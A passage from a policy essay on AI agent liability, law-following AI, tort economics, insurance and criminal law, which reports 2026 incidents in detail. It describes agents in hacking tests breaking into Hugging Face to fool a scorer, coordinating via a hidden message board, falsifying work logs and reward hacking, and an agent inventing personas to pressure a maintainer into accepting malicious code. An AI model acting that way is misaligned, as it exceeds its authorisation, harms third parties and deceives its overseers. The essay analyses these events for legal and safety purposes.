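The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers describes, argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful. A court could then threaten to take away money or computing power that a system needed for its goals. This form of deterrence requires the system to have goals but not feelings. However, these rights might also help an AI system build up wealth and power legally, and nobody has shown that a fine would influence an AI agent the way it influences a company.

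Shruti Rajagopalan doubts that legal personhood would solve the problem. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. Legal authorities can find, question and replace those people. An AI agent may act with no such person behind it, and giving it legal status wouldn't supply one.

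In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose giving AI agents legal duties without personhood. (Ketan Ramakrishnan is also Ball's co-author.) An AI agent would become a "legal actor", an entity whose actions count legally as its own and which owes duties but need not have rights. Lawyers already accept the reverse for infants, who have rights and hardly any duties. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clearest historical example of people with duties and no rights is slavery, which they reject as a model, and that withholding rights from AI agents forever may prove hard.

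O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the objection that AI is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. People blame the attacker for a stabbing, but if a knife could recognise that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, they argue, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. AI agents can already read laws and reason about them to some extent, so O'Keefe and colleagues think the law should require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high.

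Many legal duties refer to a mental state such as intent or knowledge, and Ayres and Balkin deny that AI has any intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may largely be a disposition to do what advances a goal and avoid what frustrates it, and that a machine could have this disposition without being conscious. A court could infer an AI agent's intention from its instructions, training and written reasoning, though the written reasoning is often incomplete. Alternatively, legislators could write a separate legal code for AI agents that leaves out mental states. An agent would then break the rule against deceptive sales if it made a false statement to get someone's property, whether or not it "knew" the statement was false.

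Humans would still be responsible for the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers and users to have a duty to ensure their agents follow the law, in addition to liability for harm. This duty matters most where liability is weak, above all in government, because American law often shields officials and the state from lawsuits. An agent built only to be loyal would carry out an illegal order to spy on the president's opponents, which a human employee may refuse.

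In practice the proposal restricts the technology, since it limits which agents anyone may deploy. If developers could meet the requirement, a billing agent would stop at the contractor's password and report that it couldn't finish the job. If they couldn't, the requirement would amount to a ban on AI agents wherever it applied. O'Keefe and colleagues were fairly optimistic, and noted that OpenAI's published rules for its models in February 2025 already required them to comply with applicable laws, although it was unclear how well the models did so. Seventeen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Hiltzik, the company had switched off safeguards for that test, so the break-in doesn't show how an agent built to follow the law would behave.

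## Whether the agents in the 2026 incidents did what they were told

The break-in at Hugging Face can still help to settle whether agents go beyond their instructions. Ferguson says audit trails show that they don't. CNA reports this as a general claim, but in Townhall's fuller quotation he limits it to "a lot of these circumstances". He doesn't name the audit trails in the remarks Townhall quotes.

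Ferguson is plainly right in the sense that people gave all of these agents a task, and in the best-documented cases the task was to hack something. But an instruction to attack a test target is not an instruction to attack a third party, so his claim depends on what each instruction covered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it to measure how well its models could hack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach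 would fail.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In its August technical report, OpenAI said it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability and that the filters would have flagged the exercises themselves. This is a narrower reason than Hiltzik gave in the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI relied instead on isolating the agents, which were not supposed to reach the open internet or one another.

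According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands inside the company's live systems, gained administrator-level access to part of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, and many agents noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but continued because its exercise seemed impossible and other agents were doing it. One agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to private data, asked the other agents for their consent, and dropped the idea when one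 objected that this would be manipulating a person. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of the agents did so.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the code that proved success in an exercise without breaking into the target, but they thought a scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the code the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked, so that they could fool it. The investigators had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The investigators warn that the two motives were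 often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's own report describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

The check that worried the agents didn't exist. OpenAI had never set it up, so they could have passed by simply submitting the code.

If Wijk and colleagues are right about the motive, that counts against Ferguson's argument. An agent that looks up the answer is cheating at its exercise, but one that tries to fool the scorer is also working against the means it expects its operator to use to enforce the instructions.

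Some of the agents took orders from other agents. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators examined, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or they were dividing it up. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of completing their exercises, so that the rest could learn from the results. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had less to lose. Still, OpenAI had told each agent to complete an exercise, and some sacrificed theirs to help agents they were never meant to meet.

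Another difficulty with Ferguson's reliance on audit trails is that agents had falsified part of the record of what they did in about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out larger ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors.

The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. These limits cast doubt mostly on the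 details of what the agents did and why, and much less on the original instructions, which OpenAI wrote and which nobody claims mentioned Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with internet access that the rules didn't allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using a message board in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

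By late on 4 July the agents had overloaded a shared software service until it failed. OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of the service. The company replaced it, closed the gap the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood that there was a message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

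Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents breaking into its own systems, and a day later it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, which had ended a week earlier.

This history supports Ferguson's view of who is responsible. A company that restarts a test two days after discovering that its agents have taken over a piece of its software can't easily say that nobody could have expected trouble. But the history doesn't support his account of what happened. OpenAI failed to stop its agents, which is different from telling them to attack, and that matters for any law that requires intent.

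### Britain's tests and two other disclosures

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar experience in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The exercise took place on a simulated network, but AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

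In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour.

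AISI says that nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone. It also admits that it hadn't specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed telling. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the institute's technical report as saying that the agents hadn't been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". OpenAI, however, said that its model's two actions involved using the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. The two accounts could both be true if the prompt banned some uses of the internet and didn't mention others.

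On AISI's account, the Mythos 5 agent broke no explicit rule, so Ferguson's claim fits this case better than the Hugging Face case, but it still isn't quite right. If a manager tells a clerk to get a contract signed by Friday and the clerk forges the signature, the clerk wasn't following an instruction to forge it, even though the manager never mentioned forgery.

AISI has since tested whether agents launch attacks nobody requested, using a full simulation that put no real organisation at risk. It gave agents a hacking exercise and counted how often they also attacked targets outside it. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's hacking filters off, did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

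According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In one case, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. How this bears on Ferguson's claim depends on the configuration errors. If they made real companies look like part of the exercise, the models may have followed their instructions as they understood them, and the mistake was Anthropic's. If the errors only gave the models internet access, the case is more like the Hugging Face incident.

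In Austin, Ferguson was asked about the OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's Medicare health portal. In the answer Townhall quotes, he didn't say what the agent's instructions were. To show that it did what it was told, he would need to cite an instruction that named the portal or was broad enough to include it.

### A badly built test or a goal nobody chose

Mitchell blames the people who designed OpenAI's test, and there is good evidence that the design mattered. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and agents with more room were more likely to join the board. If the exercises had all been solvable and the limits on reasoning tighter, the attack might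 not have happened.

Others think the agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them. AISI takes this view of the deception in its own tests, which it considers a by-product of an agent's persistence at its task. OpenAI, too, calls its agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". On this view, the models have learned to do whatever seems likely to succeed, including things their operators would forbid, and a careless test gives them the chance to do so.

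Most of what happened in July fits both readings. Broken exercises, missing filters and ignored alarms are signs of a badly run test, but a tendency to try any route to a passing score would also show up under those conditions. The agents' apparent lack of malice doesn't settle the question either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be finding out what it could do. Either a confusing test or such a tendency could explain that behavior.

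Comparing models in the same test is more informative. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models never did so in 44 runs. If the test conditions were the whole explanation, the rates should have been closer. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The simulated tests show a similar gap between Astra and Sol, but those percentages count only the attacks that the models carried out, so Sol may have tried more often than its figure suggests.

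AISI also reports that impossible tasks don't fully explain what its agents did. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended and still went after outsiders, though the test's design did give it an open internet connection. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If an agent mistook the whole internet for part of a game, that would be less worrying than if it knew the people were real and carried on.

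OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing how it responded to different inputs. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time that way and was also rewarded. Over one of the model's training runs, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often.

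Mitchell could accept all of this, since people also designed the training. But the failure would then lie in the training, an earlier stage than the one she names. A better-built test might have protected Hugging Face without changing the model's habits, which could then carry over to later tasks.

One of OpenAI's later experiments favours her reading. The company repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise could fall more than a hundredfold. If the result is confirmed, ordinary precautions prevent most of the behaviour. However, it is preliminary and comes from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe. A hundredfold reduction from one run in ten would still leave one in a thousand, or thousands of cases in a service that runs millions of tasks.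 AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

Before the investigation at OpenAI began, METR had proposed questions that an inquiry into such an incident should answer. According to The Decoder, these included whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI covered none of these questions, so outsiders haven't checked the company's account of its training.

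A direct test would give several models the same solvable exercises, tell them clearly that everything else is off limits, and leave a simulated way out. If the agents almost never took it, Mitchell's explanation would look much stronger, and better test design might be enough. If they kept taking it, and more capable models attempted it more often, developers would have to change how they train the models, or hold the models back until they could make that change.

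## Whether paying for harm would make developers careful

Changing how a model learns, or delaying its release until someone works out how to change it, takes time and money. Supporters of liability expect developers to spend both once they have to pay for the damage their agents do. Economists who study law have examined this expectation for decades, mostly for drivers, factories and power stations. Their results support it fairly well for ordinary accidents but much less for enormous ones.

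### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose a patient dies in one of the ambulances that the hospital in the earlier example had to divert, and her family sues the company that trained the model. In the United States, the claim would fall mainly under state tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful injuries. The family could try three routes.

The most familiar claim is negligence. The family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her death. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI and tort, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a claimant has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that declining to build or release the model doesn't count. After a traffic accident, he writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*,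 a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether his trip was worth the danger to others. The family could argue that the developer should have tested whether its agents use stray passwords. But if it had run all the usual tests, and nobody knew how to train that behavior out of a model, the family would probably lose.

The family might instead call the model a defective product. Manufacturers are in theory strictly liable for injuries from defects, but many American courts call a design defective only if the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative, so the case would repeat most of the argument about reasonable care. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under either test, the family must first persuade the court that a model is a product, since courts have often treated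 software as a service or as information.

Finally, the family could ask the court to treat frontier AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with dynamite. Anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the harm it causes, so the family would have to prove that the agent caused the death, but not that anyone made a mistake. Courts reserve this rule for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everybody takes care. Weil thinks that creating powerful systems nobody understands should qualify. A judge might agree about training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do, but still decide that using software to match invoices is neither uncommon nor highly dangerous.

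(In California, the developer couldn't answer any of these claims by saying that the AI acted autonomously.)

### Chatbot deaths and Europe's new product law

In 2024, Weil considered negligence the only clearly available route. American courts have since become more open to product liability claims in lawsuits over chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case the following January, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

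The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They claim defective design and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that OpenAI rushed the model to market. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says he got around its safeguards in breach of its terms. Several more families sued the company in November.

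Both companies changed their products before any court had ordered them to pay. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine lawsuit, and Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s having open-ended chats. This is some evidence that the threat of liability makes developers more careful. But the FTC had also opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, senators had held a hearing, and newspapers had covered both deaths widely, so nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed. The lawsuits also concerned harms the companies could afford to pay for.

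The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would settle by statute whether AI is a product. The European Union has already done so with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured them, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes proving either point excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence.

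The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Higher courts probably won't have interpreted it for years. It compensates people but not companies, so the patient's family could use it, but the hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of its servers. A developer can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has ruled this defence out. The defence might be very useful to developers of models that nobody fully understands.

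A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped the hospital more by making it easier for companies as well as individuals to prove fault under each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

### Four conditions for relying on lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asks when society should make people pay for the harm they cause and when it should tell them beforehand what to do. He argues that the answer depends on whether the government or the injurer knows more about the danger, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

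Liability works well when the injurer knows more than the government, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the injurer. Frontier developers see their models months before anyone else. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that agencies are badly placed to write detailed rules for a technology that developers understand better. He adds that rules can enforce well-established precautions but can't easily make a company look for new ones. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for new precautions.

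But developers have less of an advantage if they don't understand the danger either, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face showed. The threat of damages may encourage a company to investigate a danger it already suspects, but it is less useful against one that nobody there has thought of.

Victims can sue only if they know whom to sue. Weil expects that people will often be able to trace AI harms to a particular system, unlike climate damage, which nobody can trace to one power station. The break-ins of 2026 partly support his view, since investigators did connect the agents to their developers. However, Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI had realised that its agents were responsible, and an agent that logs in with a contractor's password looks at first like the contractor.

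*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard correction for injurers who sometimes escape liability. If a company has to pay for only a fraction *q* of the harm it causes, courts should multiply damages by 1/*q*. So if hospitals can trace one break-in in four to a developer, that developer should pay four times the harm. The multiplier doesn't help when nobody has a right to sue. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model that its rivals learn from, and the leading developer, under pressure, releases something dangerous too early. No court would make the first company pay for the resulting harm.

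Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell reports estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, similarly puts the victims' share at about half, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. But liability costs money only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator needs staff every year even if nothing goes wrong. That saving is large when millions of people create a danger, as drivers do, but small in an industry with so few frontier developers.

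None of this rules out relying mainly on lawsuits. The condition that frontier AI fits worst is the ability to pay.

### A trillion-dollar accident

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes an injurer with $30,000. A $100,000 accident costs him no more than a $30,000 one, so the other $70,000 of harm has no effect on what he does. Economists call an injurer who can't pay in full "judgment-proof".

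Let *x* be what an injurer spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. Under strict liability, an injurer who can pay for all the harm faces the same sum, so self-interest leads to the right amount of care. An injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, and spends too little.

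Suppose a frontier developer has $200 billion to lose, and each year its models have a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A better monitoring system would halve that chance to 0.1%, preventing an average of $1 billion in harm a year. But the company can lose only $200 billion in a disaster, so the system would save it an average of 0.1% of that, or $200 million a year. If the system costs $500 million a year, the benefit to the public is twice the cost, but the company would lose an average of $300 million a year by installing it, so a company that cares only about profit would refuse.

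Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose courts would find any developer without the monitoring system negligent. Installing the system would then cut the company's expected bill from $400 million a year (0.2% of $200 billion) to zero, so the company would spend up to $400 million on it. That is twice as much as under strict liability, but still less than $500 million.

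| Yearly cost of the system | Is it worth it for society? | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Yes | Company installs it | Company installs it |
| $300 million | Yes | Company refuses | Company installs it |
| $500 million | Yes | Company refuses | Company refuses |
| $1.2 billion | No | Company refuses | Courts don't require it |

Negligence law has a drawback of its own. A company that has installed the system pays nothing for the 0.1% risk that remains, even though that risk costs everyone else an average of $1 billion a year, so it has no financial reason to ask whether it should be building such models at all. Economists distinguish between how carefully someone does a thing and how much of it they do, and negligence law mostly controls the first.

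These figures are invented, and a richer company would have more reason to be careful. One with $500 billion to lose would break even on the monitoring system. Managers may also care about more than money. But much of a frontier developer's value comes from investors' expectations of future profits. A disaster could destroy that value whether or not anyone sued, so liability adds less deterrence than the $200 billion suggests, and victims couldn't collect most of that sum.

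Shavell considers several remedies. A law could require a minimum level of assets, but this would shut out companies that could easily pay for the average harm but not for the worst case. Courts could hold parent companies or shareholders liable, which helps if they have more money than the company and some control over it. The threat of prison can still influence a manager whose company has nothing left to lose. Legislators can also regulate safety directly. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best, since regulators misjudge risks and injurers sometimes escape paying.

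### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil wants to rely mainly on tort law, though he agrees that it would have to change first. He is answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who want tort law to fill gaps until regulators take over.

He would combine strict liability with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to make companies pay for disasters they have risked but not caused. Courts would award these damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, because they could not collect after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the legal system.

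In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

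Punitive damages for near misses could change the company's decision about the monitoring system. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of a near miss each year, fifty times the chance of the disaster itself. If each near miss cost it $20 billion in punitive damages, it would expect to pay $2 billion a year, which equals the full average yearly cost of the disaster. If the monitoring system halved near misses as well as disasters, it would save the company $1 billion a year, and the company would willingly spend $500 million on it.

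That works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If there were two near misses for each disaster, the company would have to pay $500 billion for each near miss, which is more than it has. Weil concedes that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

A company might also eliminate near misses without reducing the larger danger. It could train its agents out of the clumsy deceptions that people catch, while an agent capable of patient deception stayed as dangerous as before. In a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a problem and says he would make punitive damages depend heavily on whether the precautions that prevent the small harm also reduce the large risk. That is sensible, but it would give the jury one more thing that is hard to estimate.

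The jury has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If it chose 0.002% instead of 0.2% in the drug case, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $20 million. A sceptic like Vermeer would say no evidence could settle which figure was right. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. They also have to make it before anyone has seen how the system fails. This is a good reply to people who favour regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

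The attack on Hugging Face would be a test of liability. The theft may have done fairly limited damage, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could cause a disaster. A jury would have to decide how close OpenAI's agents came to such a disaster in July 2026, without considering what a later model might do.

Current law is a serious obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* finds no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The ratio in the drug case is 200 to one. Weil thinks judges have the power to make most of these changes but legislatures are more likely to make them.

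### Insurers as gatekeepers

The last part of the plan is compulsory insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover the model or raised enough capital to cover it alone. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. He likes it because the developer starts paying for the risk on the day it deploys the model, and because someone more cautious than the developer has to agree to the deployment. Harvard Law School's announcement of his February talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists insurance alongside strict liability and punitive damages, so he hasn't abandoned any of the three.

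Shavell's work suggests that compulsory insurance could make companies less careful. Suppose an electric utility worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can check how well the utility trains its operators, it can charge less for good training, and the utility will provide it. If the insurer can't check, the utility pays the same premium either way. Shavell points out that it may then take less care than it would have with its own $200 million at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about insurers that can't observe care.

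An AI insurer would have a lot to check. Even the investigators to whom OpenAI gave access had more material than they could read, and the agents had falsified some of it. An insurer could require better access as a condition of cover, and that requirement might improve safety more than the insurance itself.

Insurers have so far mostly pulled back from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, issued optional wording for January 2026 that removes harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for some of its policies. These changes mainly affect ordinary businesses like the billing firm, which could be liable for harm its agent causes and have no insurance for it. A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, but no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. Under Weil's plan, insurers could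 in effect block a frontier model's release by refusing to cover it, unless its developer had enough money of its own.

The United States dealt with a similar problem in 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the liability of nuclear power companies and made them insure up to the cap. Van der Merwe and his colleagues suggest the act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but that it removes the reason to prevent the largest accidents. Regulators could accept that for nuclear power because they knew how to make a plant safe by other means. Weil doesn't think anyone knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI.

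### Ball's private regulators

Ball would keep judges and juries away from cases in which a customer has misused a model. If someone defrauds you by telephone, you can't sue the phone company. A power company must pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer commits a crime with its electricity. Ball thinks AI is becoming a foundation for everything else people do, as telephone service and electricity are.

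He adds that negligence depends on what a company could foresee, and that people use intelligence for everything. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker a human mind. He asks whether an owner who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone does with a mind from then on.

Negligence law makes people pay only for foreseeable harm that they could have prevented with reasonable care. The owner of the spring in Ball's story can't make water that won't help a murderer, but developers already train their models to refuse some requests. Ball's comparison is stronger when a harmful request looks innocent, as with the phishing email that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

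Ball's practical objections are harder to answer. Lawyers sue whoever has the most money. If Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built partly on Anthropic's models, injured someone, the easiest target would be Anthropic, even if it had little to do with the harm. Most lawsuits end in a settlement or a dismissal, so they create few precedents. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and even towns struggling to get insurance. Ball also worries that one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

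In place of these lawsuits, he proposes private regulators that the government would license. Each would publish safety and security standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. A certified developer couldn't be sued in tort for its customers' misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Several private regulators can try different methods, but developers might all choose the most lenient one. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer it had certified would immediately lose its protection from lawsuits. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax regulators. However, officials might hesitate to use a penalty that exposed half the industry because of one company's failure.

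The plan also depends on the tort system that Ball criticises. A developer that expected to win its lawsuits would gain little from certification, so tougher liability would make certification more attractive. Once certified, a developer would have less reason to do more than the standard required. Ball would allow legislators to limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Developers would then remain liable for the largest disasters, where the threat of a lawsuit is least effective.

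Ball and Weil agree about liability for the best-known incident of 2026. More than a year before it happened, Ball wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, the company could and probably should be liable. The liability protection he proposes doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI.

The billing agent is a harder case. The developer wasn't using the model, and the clerk who asked for matched invoices didn't obviously misuse it. Read literally, the protection wouldn't apply, because nobody had misused anything. The developer would surely argue that leaving an agent alone overnight with a hospital's login page was misuse. A legislature that adopted Ball's plan would need to decide this in advance, because the most worrying agents are those that cause harm when their users have done nothing wrong.

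### The risk that remains

Some conservative critics object that liability leaves some risk in place. Even a developer that could pay for all the harm it caused would stop adding precautions once the next one cost more than the harm it prevented. After the company in the example installs its monitoring system, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster remains each year, or about 3% over 30 years. If its models earn more than the risk costs, the company will carry on, and most economists would say it should.

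This objection has little force for damaged servers, because money can replace them. It is much stronger for deaths, because the people who die receive nothing and never agreed to the price. Still, every rule short of a ban, including speed limits and licences for nuclear plants, tolerates some risk.

Weil says that no set of rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability could guarantee safety. He takes this as a reason to make developers pay for the risk. Someone who thought the remaining chance of disaster was 3% a year could accept everything he says about rules and still prefer the ban.

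## Whether criminal and consumer law reach unintended acts by AI agents

Breaking into computers is also a crime, and a prison sentence may worry a manager whose company could easily afford the damages. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators to take any of the long reports on OpenAI's summer and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes him as saying the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

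Comparing the agents to an employee also shows why a prosecution would be difficult. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known what he was doing, so a court could have convicted him. OpenAI's agents aren't people, and nobody at the company had told them to attack Hugging Face.

### A break-in that nobody intended

Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that for most crimes, American prosecutors must prove both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind (*mens rea*), such as intent or knowledge. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer without authorisation.

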